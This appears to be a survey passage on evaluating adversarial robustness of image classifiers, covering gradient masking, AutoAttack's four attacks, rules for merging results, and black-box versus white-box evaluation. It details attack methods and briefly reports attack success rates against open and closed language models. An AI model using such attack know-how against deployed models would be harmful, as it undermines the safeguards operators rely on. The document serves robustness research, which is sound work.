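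Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested classifiers that label an input by comparing it with training examples. For one of them, with clothing images and a budget of 8, accuracy was 78.63% under SPSA and 66.33% under gradient descent. They took such results as confirming that there was no masking. However, their SPSA averaged 16 or 32 random samples per step, while Uesato and colleagues used up to 8,192, so it might well have been weaker than even a flawed gradient attack. The comparison did still reveal masking in one family of models, the Laplace random-feature classifiers.

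Even a strong black-box attack can fail alongside the gradient attacks. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence to show this. They placed a small denoising network in front of a finished classifier and trained only that front end, very gently and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the images, yet it masked the gradients. They then combined three such models into a randomised ensemble, which picks one of the three at random each time it runs. These are their results for one type of network on 500 CIFAR-10 images:

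| Model | No attack | Gradient descent | Square Attack | Gradients that bypass the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three plain networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats gradient descent. The random choice of network from the ensemble defeats the Square Attack, because the two scores the attack compares may come from different networks. With both protections in place, the Square Attack still does 15 points better than gradient descent. That gap should make a reader suspicious, but neither result is close to the true figure.

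The warning almost disappeared when Boytsov and colleagues started from adversarially trained classifiers. The ensemble kept 92.4% accuracy after all the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, a standard suite, and adding the black-box Square Attack lowered that only to 90.8%, a difference of eight images out of 500. But accuracy fell to 18.2% on adversarial examples that the group had built using the classifier without its front end.

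In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues had already warned that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks. The attack that exposed the ensemble was the transfer test they recommended, with the undefended classifier as the substitute. A researcher who ran only the gradient-free check would have missed the problem.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) relies on that kind of check, treating its robustness figures as unlikely to be inflated because its attack suite includes the black-box Square Attack. This is more reasonable for models that make no random choices, but such models can also defeat both white-box and black-box attacks.

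*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that give every real class a dummy partner. A CIFAR-10 classifier of this type has 20 outputs instead of 10, and if the dummy for "cat" scores highest, the system answers "cat". Training steers adversarial examples towards the dummy of the correct class. An ordinary attack tries to raise any other output above the correct one. The dummy is the easiest to raise, but raising it leaves the final answer unchanged.

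The leading defence of this type kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, that lowered the scores of the correct class and its dummy class together. This attack reduced accuracy to 29.52%. AutoAttack's gradient attacks and its Square Attack had all optimised the same wrong objective, so comparing their results could not have revealed the fault.

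## Combining several attacks into one robustness figure

AutoAttack's figure of 58.61% for the dummy-class defence combines the results of four attacks. There are at least three ways to combine results, and they can give very different figures.

Suppose a laboratory runs a set A of attacks on the same N test inputs. As before, c_a(x) is 1 if the model still labels input x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The average over attacks is

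$$R_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}c_a(x)\right]$$

The lowest single-attack accuracy is the figure for whichever attack did the most damage overall:

$$R_{\text{low}}=\min_{a\in A}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}c_a(x)\right]$$

The per-example worst case counts an input as broken if any attack in the set breaks it:

$$R_{\text{ex}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[\min_{a\in A}c_a(x)\right]$$

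Suppose a model labels ten images correctly when it isn't attacked. Attack A makes it mislabel images 1 to 6, and attack B makes it mislabel images 5 to 8.

| | Images 1–4 | Images 5–6 | Images 7–8 | Images 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Broken | Broken | Correct | Correct |
| Attack B | Correct | Broken | Broken | Correct |

Accuracy is 40% under attack A and 60% under attack B, so the average is 50% and the lower figure is 40%. The model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so its per-example worst-case accuracy is 20%.

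The per-example worst-case figure is never higher than the lowest single-attack figure, which is never higher than the average. If the model is deterministic, all three are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and the per-example figure is the tightest.

Averaging also lets a researcher make a defence look better by testing it against useless attacks. Adding an attack C that fails on every input raises the average from 50% to 66.7%, although the model has not changed. The other two figures stay the same.

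Calculating the per-example figure requires a record of which images each attack broke. From the totals alone, we know only that A broke six images and B broke four. The figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the two sets don't overlap, to 40%, if A broke all four of the images that B did.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example rule, partly because it avoids inconclusive comparisons in which one defence is better against attack X and another is better against attack Y. For example, the defences by Zhang and Wang and by Carmon and colleagues ranked in one order under a gradient attack and in the opposite order under the Square Attack. In Croce and Hein's merged figures, Carmon and colleagues' defence scores higher, at 59.53% compared with 36.64% for Zhang and Wang's.

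### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 because they thought even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could evaluate a defence poorly. They blamed the lack of a test that worked without tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack has no settings for the user to choose, and it combines three white-box attacks with one black-box attack.

Two of the white-box attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically. Each runs for 100 steps, starting with large ones and checking progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

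These two attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a classifier is extremely confident. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

z_y is the model's raw score for the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would make the classifier look far more confident without changing its decisions or this ratio. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

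The remaining white-box attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The black-box attack is the Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack merges the four results by the per-example rule. Croce and Hein want different kinds of attack in the set because some classifiers defeat one attack almost completely but fall to another, and because two attacks with similar totals may break different images. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Their example is projected gradient descent and an older method that differs from it only in its starting point.

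### Results on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result differed by 0.03 points from the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of gradient descent, a test that requires much more computation.

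Three of the models, all trained on CIFAR-10, show what combining attacks can add. The figures are robust accuracies on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% | 93.52% | 89.69% |
| Gradient descent, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 89.48% | 61.74% |
| Gradient descent, DLR | 32.34% | 0.00% | 59.54% |
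| FAB | 79.28% | 0.00% | 60.12% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 20.44% | 35.82% | 66.63% |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 0.00% | 59.53% |
| Originally reported | 52.4% | 31.4% | 62.5% |

Xiao and colleagues' model best shows why the suite should include a black-box attack. FAB broke no images, and the best gradient attack left 32.34% of images correctly classified. The Square Attack broke at least 1,190 images that this gradient attack missed. The white-box attacks still helped, breaking 194 images that survived the Square Attack.

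Running only the cross-entropy attack and the Square Attack on Pang and colleagues' model would have shown that something was wrong with the gradient attack, because the model's accuracy was 89.48% under the white-box cross-entropy attack and only 35.82% under the black-box Square Attack. But combining those two results would still have given a robust accuracy of at least 31.78% for a model with no robustness at all. Changing the loss function in the gradient attack reduced accuracy to zero, so the Square Attack could not lower the combined figure any further.

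For Carmon and colleagues' model, adding the other three attacks to the DLR attack lowered the robustness figure by only 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000.

Carmon and colleagues' model is closer to the usual case. The paper's main table covers 46 of the 49 models, and for 41 of them the merged figure is within 0.7 points of the lowest single-attack figure. The largest gap is 2.17 points. These results agree with Carlini and colleagues' 2019 statement that the strongest attack often comes very close to the per-example worst case. A suite therefore helps mostly by including the right attack for each model, and the merging rule usually matters much less.

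How often a black-box attack is the strongest depends on the data. In that table, the Square Attack gave the lowest figure of any single attack, or tied for it, on all nine handwritten-digit classifiers. It did so on only one of the 37 models for colour photographs, Xiao and colleagues' model.

### The dispute over DEEPSEC

The DEEPSEC platform (Ling et al., 2019) tested 16 attacks against 13 defences and ranked the defences partly by average accuracy. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that many of the results were misleading.

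Carlini objected to averaging robustness across threat models. Some of the attacks limited the change to each pixel, others the number of pixels changed, and others the Euclidean distance from the original image. Carlini explained that an average robustness of 60% over these attacks would describe an attacker who first picks a threat model at random, with a 50% chance of the per-pixel limit, 45% of the distance limit and 5% of the limit on the number of pixels. The attacker then picks a random attack of that type and fails 60% of the time. Carlini commented that "no attacker would follow this protocol".

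Averages are also a poor guide within one threat model. DEEPSEC gave its highest average on CIFAR-10 to NAT, a form of adversarial training that stronger attacks had already shown to be less robust than that of Mądry and colleagues. Averaging may not be the only cause of this wrong ranking, because Carlini also found that DEEPSEC had trained its version of the Mądry defence for 20 passes through the data when it needed 83.

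DEEPSEC also wrongly described its test as white-box. Ling and colleagues built their adversarial examples on undefended models and then tried them on the defended ones, so against the defended models this was a transfer attack with no queries.

In some comparisons, the attacks were scored on different sets of images. Against one defence, an attack called LLC had a success rate of 39%, and its iterated version, ILLC, had 16.3%. But LLC's rate came from only the 134 images on which it had fooled the undefended model, while ILLC's came from all 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. A per-example worst case can't be computed from these results, since it needs every attack's result on every image.

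The DEEPSEC team replied on GitHub in a thread Carlini had opened, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). They pointed out that the paper had stated early on that it assumed an attacker who has full knowledge of the target model but doesn't know about the defence. They also argued that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Users could attack most of the defended models directly by loading them into the DEEPSEC code.

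Being unable to prove that an adaptive attack is the best one doesn't justify reporting a looser upper bound on robustness when a tighter one is available. If the code could already attack the defended models, Ling and colleagues could have run their standard attacks on them without designing anything new. Their stated assumption of "full knowledge" referred to the undefended model, but the scores in the table were for the defended ones.

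Carlini answered that the paper should repeat that it considered only transfer attacks wherever it drew a general conclusion. A speaker at a security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

### Which rule fits which attacker

Each merging rule can be right for some purpose, depending on who the attacker is and whether they can find out which of their attempts worked.

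| Merging rule | What it estimates | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | Accuracy against a known mixture of attacks | The weights match how often each attack occurs |
| Lowest single-attack accuracy | Accuracy against someone who uses one attack for every input | The attacker can't tell which attempts worked |
| Per-example worst case | An upper bound on worst-case accuracy | One attacker could run every attack, and successes are repeatable |

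Suppose a spam filter's operator knows from the logs that 90% of attacks use method B and 10% use method A. With the figures from the ten-image example, expected accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%, or 58%. This is a sensible forecast for next week if the mixture stays the same, but it doesn't measure the filter's robustness, because spammers who notice that A works better will switch to it. An equally weighted average isn't even a forecast unless attackers use all the methods equally often.

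The lowest accuracy under any single attack suits an attacker who gets no feedback. Suppose A and B are transfer attacks, and the attacker may submit only one version of each image and can't test it beforehand. If they use A on every image, they break six and leave the model with 40% accuracy. To reach 20%, they would have to know that images 7 and 8 need B.

An attacker with the weights can try every attack and keep whatever works, and an outsider with enough queries can do much the same. The per-example rule gives the right figure for both. It also suits an evaluator who only wants to know how many inputs have a weakness within the budget, whether or not a particular attacker would find it.

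Carlini and colleagues add the condition that all the results must come from the same threat model. AutoAttack's four attacks meet this condition if the assumed attacker has the model's weights, but not if the attacker sees only its scores. Researchers can also combine attacks with different kinds of perturbation budget into one per-example figure, but only if the threat model allows the attacker to choose between them. The figure then applies to a stronger attacker than many defences are claimed to resist, and researchers should state this when they report it.

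Successes also have to be repeatable. An input that fools a deterministic model will fool it every time, but a randomised model may give the same input a different label on the next try. Suppose each of four attacks produces an input that fools a randomised model half the time, independently of the others. If each attack is run once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The ordinary per-example rule would then count about 94% of such examples as broken, although no single input fools the model more than half the time.

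For randomised models, Croce and Hein therefore evaluated each attack five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average. Against one such defence, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 48.81%, and the combination reduced it to 45.56%. Part of this gap may still be luck, since picking the best of several noisy averages tends to favour attacks that happened to do well.

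### The best of 102 attack implementations

Researchers can also use a merged result to judge the attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. For each image, it recorded the smallest change with which any of the attacks fooled the model. It then scored each attack against a hypothetical best attack that always finds this smallest change.

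The score covers a range of perturbation budgets. For each attack, they plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the budget and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a better attack. Writing S for this area, ρ for the accuracy with no attack, and ε₀ for the budget at which a\* has broken every image, the score of attack a is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_{a^*}}$$

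An attack scores 1 if it matches a\* at every budget and 0 if it breaks nothing within ε₀.

In an invented example, attack A fools a model on three images with changes of size 1, 4 and 3, while attack B needs 2, 2 and 3. The best attack, a\*, takes the smaller of each pair, so it needs 1, 2 and 3, and ε₀ is 3. The areas are 7/3 for A, 7/3 for B and 2 for a\*. A and B therefore each score (3 − 7/3) / (3 − 2), or about 0.67, compared with 1 for the two combined.

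Cinà and colleagues found that none of the 102 attack implementations scored 100% when averaged over models, which they took as support for combining attacks. The best came close, with the gradient attacks that AutoAttack uses scoring 97.6% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under a per-pixel limit.

Scores from different implementations of the same attack could be much further apart. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all the pixel changes, the original code for AutoAttack's step-adjusting gradient descent scored 90.9%, while the version in a widely used library scored about 26%. The library version restarted the search five times by default instead of once, so it used up its allowance of model evaluations too soon. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the project by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises users to check an implementation before relying on it. A combined figure should therefore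 come with the name and version of the code as well as the names of the attacks.

The reference a\* is only the best of the attacks that someone ran. If they all fail in the same way, an attack can score 100% and still miss most of a model's weaknesses. AttackBench as published in 2024 contained no gradient-free attacks, so it would not have run Square Attack on a model like Xiao and colleagues'.

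### How reliable AutoAttack still is

AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard. AutoAttack also finds weaknesses that projected gradient descent misses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

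A single attack can also give a good estimate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, a gradient attack that directly targets classification errors instead of a substitute loss. Without any restarts, BETA gave the same robustness estimates as the AutoAttack suite. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points to single attacks that do better than the suite, including LAFEAT, which uses information from the model's inner layers. Both cases fit Croce and Hein's results, in which one well-chosen attack usually came close to the combined figure.

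*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats earlier complaints that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters if a system screens its inputs before classifying them. But it doesn't affect robust accuracy as researchers usually define it, because any change within the budget counts.

The dummy-class defence and Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble are more serious problems, because AutoAttack greatly overstated the robust accuracy of both. The agreement with BETA is reassuring for the kinds of classifier on which researchers have compared the two, but it is weak evidence about a defence with an unusual structure, which needs an attack designed for it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

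### What one number leaves out

A merged figure can hide a reversal like the one seen with thermometer encoding. Readers can't tell from the 18.50% for Xiao and colleagues' model that the gradient attacks had done badly, or how much the result depended on access to the weights. An attacker limited to the Square Attack would have left that model with 20.44% accuracy, only 1.94 points above the merged result. For Carmon and colleagues' model, the difference was 7.10 points.

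The robustness ranking of two models can even reverse when the attack changes. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared AutoAttack with black-box attacks on a group of strongly defended classifiers. AutoAttack succeeded on 27.14% of images against Swin-B and 25.95% against ConvNeXt-L, so ConvNeXt-L looks more robust. BASES, a black-box attack, reversed the order, with success rates of 0.96% against Swin-B and 1.16% against ConvNeXt-L. That 0.2-point gap would matter little when choosing between the two models. The absolute success rates matter more, because a reader who sees only the AutoAttack results could not tell that BASES succeeded on about 1% of images.

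Croce and Hein avoided most of these problems by printing the accuracy under each attack next to the merged figure. Adding the number of inputs that only one attack broke, listed by attack, would also help. In the ten-image example, four images were broken only by A, two only by B, and another two by both. To report such counts, a laboratory has to run every attack on every image. It can get the merged figure faster by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, but it then has no separate accuracy for the later attacks. If the Square Attack runs last, the report will lack a separate black-box accuracy.

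## The case for reporting robustness to outside attackers separately

People who run a classifier behind a web interface may want to know how it holds up against attackers who have only that interface. The case for giving them a separate figure has four premises:

1. Outsiders can reach many deployed models only by sending inputs and reading outputs.
2. A model's robustness to these outsiders is a different quantity from its worst-case robustness.
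3. The two quantities can rank models differently.
4. White-box attacks usually determine a merged figure such as AutoAttack's.

If all four claims hold, a merged figure leaves out information the operator needs. The claim about merged figures is fairly safe for colour photographs, since the Square Attack was the strongest single attack on only one of the 37 colour-photograph models in Croce and Hein's main table. The claim about rankings is the most open to doubt, and several studies are relevant to it.

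### Attackers who have only an interface

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual white-box assumptions "frequently unrealistic" for models that people use through cloud services. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism and proposes a weaker attacker. This attacker can download any public model trained for the same task, run a gradient attack on it and submit the results to the target, but can't train a new model or send the target many queries. *PubDef* leaves out other attacks because operators can hinder them in other ways, for example by keeping the weights secret, returning labels without scores, limiting the rate of queries and watching for suspicious patterns.

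The premise that outside attackers lack access to a model's weights holds for models that a company hosts, but not for models whose weights anyone can download. It is less certain for a model inside a product that customers take home, because they may be able to extract the weights.

Robust accuracy against an outside attacker differs from the worst-case accuracy R_W only because finding the most damaging changes can take more queries than the attacker has. Let R_B(q) be the lowest robust accuracy that an outsider could reach with q queries per image. It can only fall or stay level as q grows. With unlimited queries, the outsider could try every permitted change to an image, so for a deterministic model R_B(q) would eventually equal R_W. A figure for outsiders therefore means little without a query budget.

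*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) makes the related point that accuracy under individual attacks can't capture the full risk, because robustness varies with the type of attack and the perturbation budget.

Another reason to separate results for language models is that nobody outside the company can run a white-box attack on a closed model. Hong and colleagues therefore reported three sets of results: closed models under 16 black-box attacks, open models under the same 16, and open models under four attacks that need the weights. With no added defence, the black-box attacks succeeded on 26.5% of goals against the closed models and 36.8% against the open ones. Merging the results of all 20 attacks would have counted the four white-box attacks against the open models only.

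### Sixteen classifiers with two scores each

*RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) gave each of 16 ImageNet classifiers a white-box score and a black-box score, using the same 1,000 images. The white-box attack was a fast form of gradient descent, and the black-box attack was SurFree, a decision-based method limited to 5,000 queries per image.

They did not fix a perturbation budget. Instead they measured how accuracy falls as the permitted change D grows, and found that it closely follows a decay curve:

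$$\eta(D)=\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here η(0) is the accuracy with no attack, and λ sets how fast accuracy falls. The half-distortion D_{1/2} is the size of change that cuts accuracy to half its starting value. They measured D as the root mean square change in pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion |
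|---|---|---|---|
| SEResNeXt50 | 85.9% | 0.12 | 5.01 |
| RegNetY | 85.8% | 0.11 | 4.94 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 82.7% | 0.19 | 2.37 |
| VGG16 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp (adversarially trained) | 84.3% | 0.31 | 4.35 |
| ResNet50 (adversarially trained) | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |

NoisyStudent is more robust than SEResNeXt50 to the white-box attack but less robust to SurFree, a black-box attack. Compared with SEResNeXt50, halving NoisyStudent's accuracy takes a change about 1.6 times as large with the white-box attack, but less than half as large with SurFree.

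Maho and colleagues wrote that one kind of robustness "does not imply the other", and that their plot even shows a negative correlation. Their numbers support the first claim better than the second. Among the 14 models without adversarial training, the two rankings are nearly unrelated. The correlation is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. Across all 16, it is about +0.87, because the adversarially trained ResNet50, which has real worst-case robustness, is far ahead on both scores.

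The white-box ranking of the ordinary models also has little practical use. All 14 lose half their accuracy to a change of less than a fifth of one brightness step, so an attacker with the weights can defeat any of them. Their black-box scores vary by a factor of more than two, which matters to an operator choosing among them.

According to the paper, the black-box half-distortion is on average 20 times the white-box one, but only 4 times for the adversarially trained ResNet50 and 10 times for AdvProp. The ratios from its table are 26, 4 and 14. Either way, an outside attacker is at much less of a disadvantage relative to a white-box attacker when the model is adversarially trained.

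In their results section, Maho and colleagues say that white-box robustness shows how close images lie to the boundary between classes, and that black-box robustness shows how complicated that boundary is. In their conclusion, they swap the two. The first reading must be more accurate, because the white-box attack had already found much smaller changes that work. SurFree's score of 5.01 for SEResNeXt50 therefore measures how hard the search is without gradients, not the distance to the nearest failure.

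### Randomised defences under query attacks

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) ran 15 attacks on 16 models, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. They graphed white-box, transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks separately, plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget in one set of curves and against the number of steps or queries in another.

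They found that randomised defences resisted query attacks unusually well. One of these, random self-ensemble, adds random noise to the model and averages its predictions. The table compares it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. Their accuracy with no attack is similar, at 86.1% and 87.3%.

| Attack | Random self-ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
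| Iterated gradient attack (white-box) | 23.5% | 48.3% |
| Iterated gradient attack (transfer) | 60.0% | 70.2% |
| NES (score-based) | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| SPSA (score-based) | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| NATTACK (score-based) | 48.6% | 48.6% |

Adversarial training leads by 25 points under the white-box attack, but random self-ensemble leads by 14 points under NES and 18 under SPSA. Both NES and SPSA estimate a gradient from differences between scores, and Dong and colleagues think the ensemble's random predictions make the estimates useless. The two defences tie under NATTACK, which doesn't estimate a gradient. It learns a distribution around the image from which a random draw is likely to fool the model.

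An outsider who can query the model would choose NATTACK, so the large lead under NES and SPSA is mostly a result of weak attacks. The tie under NATTACK, the strongest of these query attacks, is still informative because a merged figure would hide it. That figure would be at most 23.5% for random self-ensemble and 48.3% for adversarial training, which suggests a big difference. Adversarial training does better again under the transfer attack, so even the ranking against outsiders depends on which kind of outsider the operator expects.

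### Defences tuned against AutoAttack

More recent evidence weakens the ranking premise. *RobustBlack* tested nine defended ImageNet classifiers with 14 black-box attacks, using 5,000 images and a budget of 4. Ten of the attacks were transfer attacks. The other four used queries, and two of those also used substitute models. *RobustBlack* concludes that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness.

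Its tables give results for both AutoAttack and the Square Attack on seven of the models. These are the attack success rates, along with those for BASES, which adjusts a set of substitute models according to the target's answers:

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.36% |
| ResNet50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet50 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 2.35% |
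| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 0.96% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.26% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.16% |

The Square Attack ranks the seven models in the same order as AutoAttack. BASES swaps some adjacent models but still separates the three weaker models from the four stronger ones. All seven were adversarially trained, so they resist attacks in much the same way, and someone choosing among them would lose little by looking only at the AutoAttack column.

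The exception is an ensemble that combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded on only 25.48% of images against it, the lowest rate of the nine. But BASES succeeded on 4.77%, the highest of the nine and about twice its rate against the small ResNet18. The paper suggests that this is because transfer attacks usually start from ordinary models, which resemble the ordinary half of the ensemble. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), classifiers also resisted adversarial examples better when the substitute had a different architecture, so a transfer result partly measures how much the substitute resembles the target.

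Most of this reversal disappeared when the attacks used robust substitute models. With an ordinary substitute, a gradient attack with momentum succeeded on 2.0% of images against the ensemble and 0.98% against ResNet18. With an adversarially trained substitute, the rates were 7.59% and 12.44%. Of the 11 attacks that used robust substitutes, eight succeeded less often against the ensemble than against the other three defended targets.

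The ensemble and random self-ensemble both looked very different to outsiders under some attacks, but much of that difference disappeared when the outsider used a better attack. A researcher who finds that black-box attacks reverse the ranking of two models should therefore try stronger black-box attacks before recommending a model on that basis.

### A defence with no white-box robustness

PubDef gives much stronger support for the ranking premise. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples from three or four public models, then attacked it with every combination of 24 public models and 11 gradient attacks. These are their ImageNet results:

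| Model | No attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model with the same architecture | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

They also report that projected gradient descent with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. A merged figure would therefore be zero for both PubDef and the undefended model, although PubDef keeps 63.0% accuracy under the transfer attacks and the undefended model keeps none. PubDef would also rank below the adversarially trained model. An operator who faces only transfer attacks and follows that ranking would choose a model that is 15.6 points less accurate on ordinary images and 26.8 points less accurate under those attacks.

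Weak attacks don't explain this reversal. PubDef's ImageNet training used one attack algorithm and three source models. Under the strongest of the other combinations, its accuracy was only 7.6 points lower than under the attacks used in training. Attacks built on several public models at once did no better in a test on CIFAR-10.

The result depends on the attacker staying within the assumed limits. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could gather data, train a private substitute model and possibly get past the defence.

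### Whether the white-box figure is enough

One objection to separate reporting is that a white-box figure already covers outsiders, because an attacker with the weights can do anything an outsider can. A model that keeps 60% accuracy against an attacker with the weights must keep at least 60% against an outsider with the same resources. The reverse doesn't hold, so the white-box figure is safer to publish if there is room for only one.

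That is a good reason to publish the white-box figure, but it doesn't make the black-box figure redundant. An operator can learn a lot about robustness to outsiders from a true worst-case accuracy of 60%, but nothing from one of zero. The published white-box figure may also be higher than the true worst case, as happened with thermometer encoding, and then the operator can't rely on it as a minimum.

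Another objection is that weights can leak. A company that chose PubDef for its 63.0% black-box result would have a model with no robustness if the weights became public. This is a strong argument against reporting *only* the black-box result, but a weaker one against reporting both, because a reader who sees 63.0% next to 0% knows how much depends on keeping the weights secret.

A third objection comes from experience. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini re-examined two defences from a leading computer-vision conference. One, Pixel Deflection, replaces some pixels with nearby ones at random and then cleans up the image. The other is the denoising network that Uesato and colleagues also broke. Athalye and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% on both, using a budget of 4, which was stricter than the original papers' budgets.

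They said they tested only white-box attacks because, in their experience, a defence that fails against attackers with full access usually fails against outsiders too. They cited an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner as support, but their note includes no black-box test. If the tendency is strong enough, reporting a separate black-box figure would rarely change the verdict on a defence that had failed a white-box test.

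In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences against an attacker who labels training images by querying the defended model, trains a substitute on those labels, and runs six gradient attacks on the substitute. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy each defence added over an undefended network facing the same attack. Seven of the nine added less than 25 points under every attack on CIFAR-10.

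Earlier researchers had used white-box attacks to expose weaknesses in four of these nine defences. On CIFAR-10, three of the four (ensemble diversity, error-correcting codes and k-winner-take-all) generally did about as well as no defence, or worse. The fourth, The Odds are Odd, applies a statistical test to detect adversarial inputs and added 31.9 points under one attack. But on a set of clothing images its average gain was only 2.3 points. Mahmood and colleagues' results therefore support Athalye and Carlini's remark as a rule of thumb with exceptions. The team left out attacks that rely on queries alone, because a little randomness in the model can stop such attacks, so the results don't test the remark for them.

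The rule of thumb also comes from defences meant to stop white-box attackers. It is a poor guide to defences like PubDef, which Sitawarin and colleagues designed to stop outside attackers and never claimed would withstand a white-box attack.

### What an outsider must spend

Two models with no worst-case robustness can take an outsider very different amounts of effort to attack. Sitawarin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with the Square Attack at two query budgets. They also tested each model with an existing defence that adds a little random noise to every input.

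| Model | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended, with noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

After 1,000 queries, the undefended model's accuracy is 0.2% without the noise and 66.2% with it. A white-box test might show almost no benefit from the noise, because an attacker who has the weights could average the gradient over many draws of it.

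These figures shouldn't reassure an operator too much. A budget of 1,000 queries is small, and Javeri and colleagues point out that determined attackers can overcome random defences by sending more queries or averaging over the randomness. Even within that budget, PubDef without noise falls from 55.2% at 100 queries to 8.8% at 1,000, so quoting only the 100-query result would be misleading.

Javeri and colleagues propose a defence without randomness whose whole purpose is to make score-based attacks cost more. It leaves the classifier alone and changes only the scores that users see. Let f be the gap between the model's two highest scores, which the attacker wants to close, and let f̃ be the same gap in the scores that the system returns. For each input, the defence looks for altered scores that solve

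$$\min_{\tilde{M}}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x \tilde{f}(x)\big\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|M(x)-\tilde{M}(x)\|_1\le\xi$$

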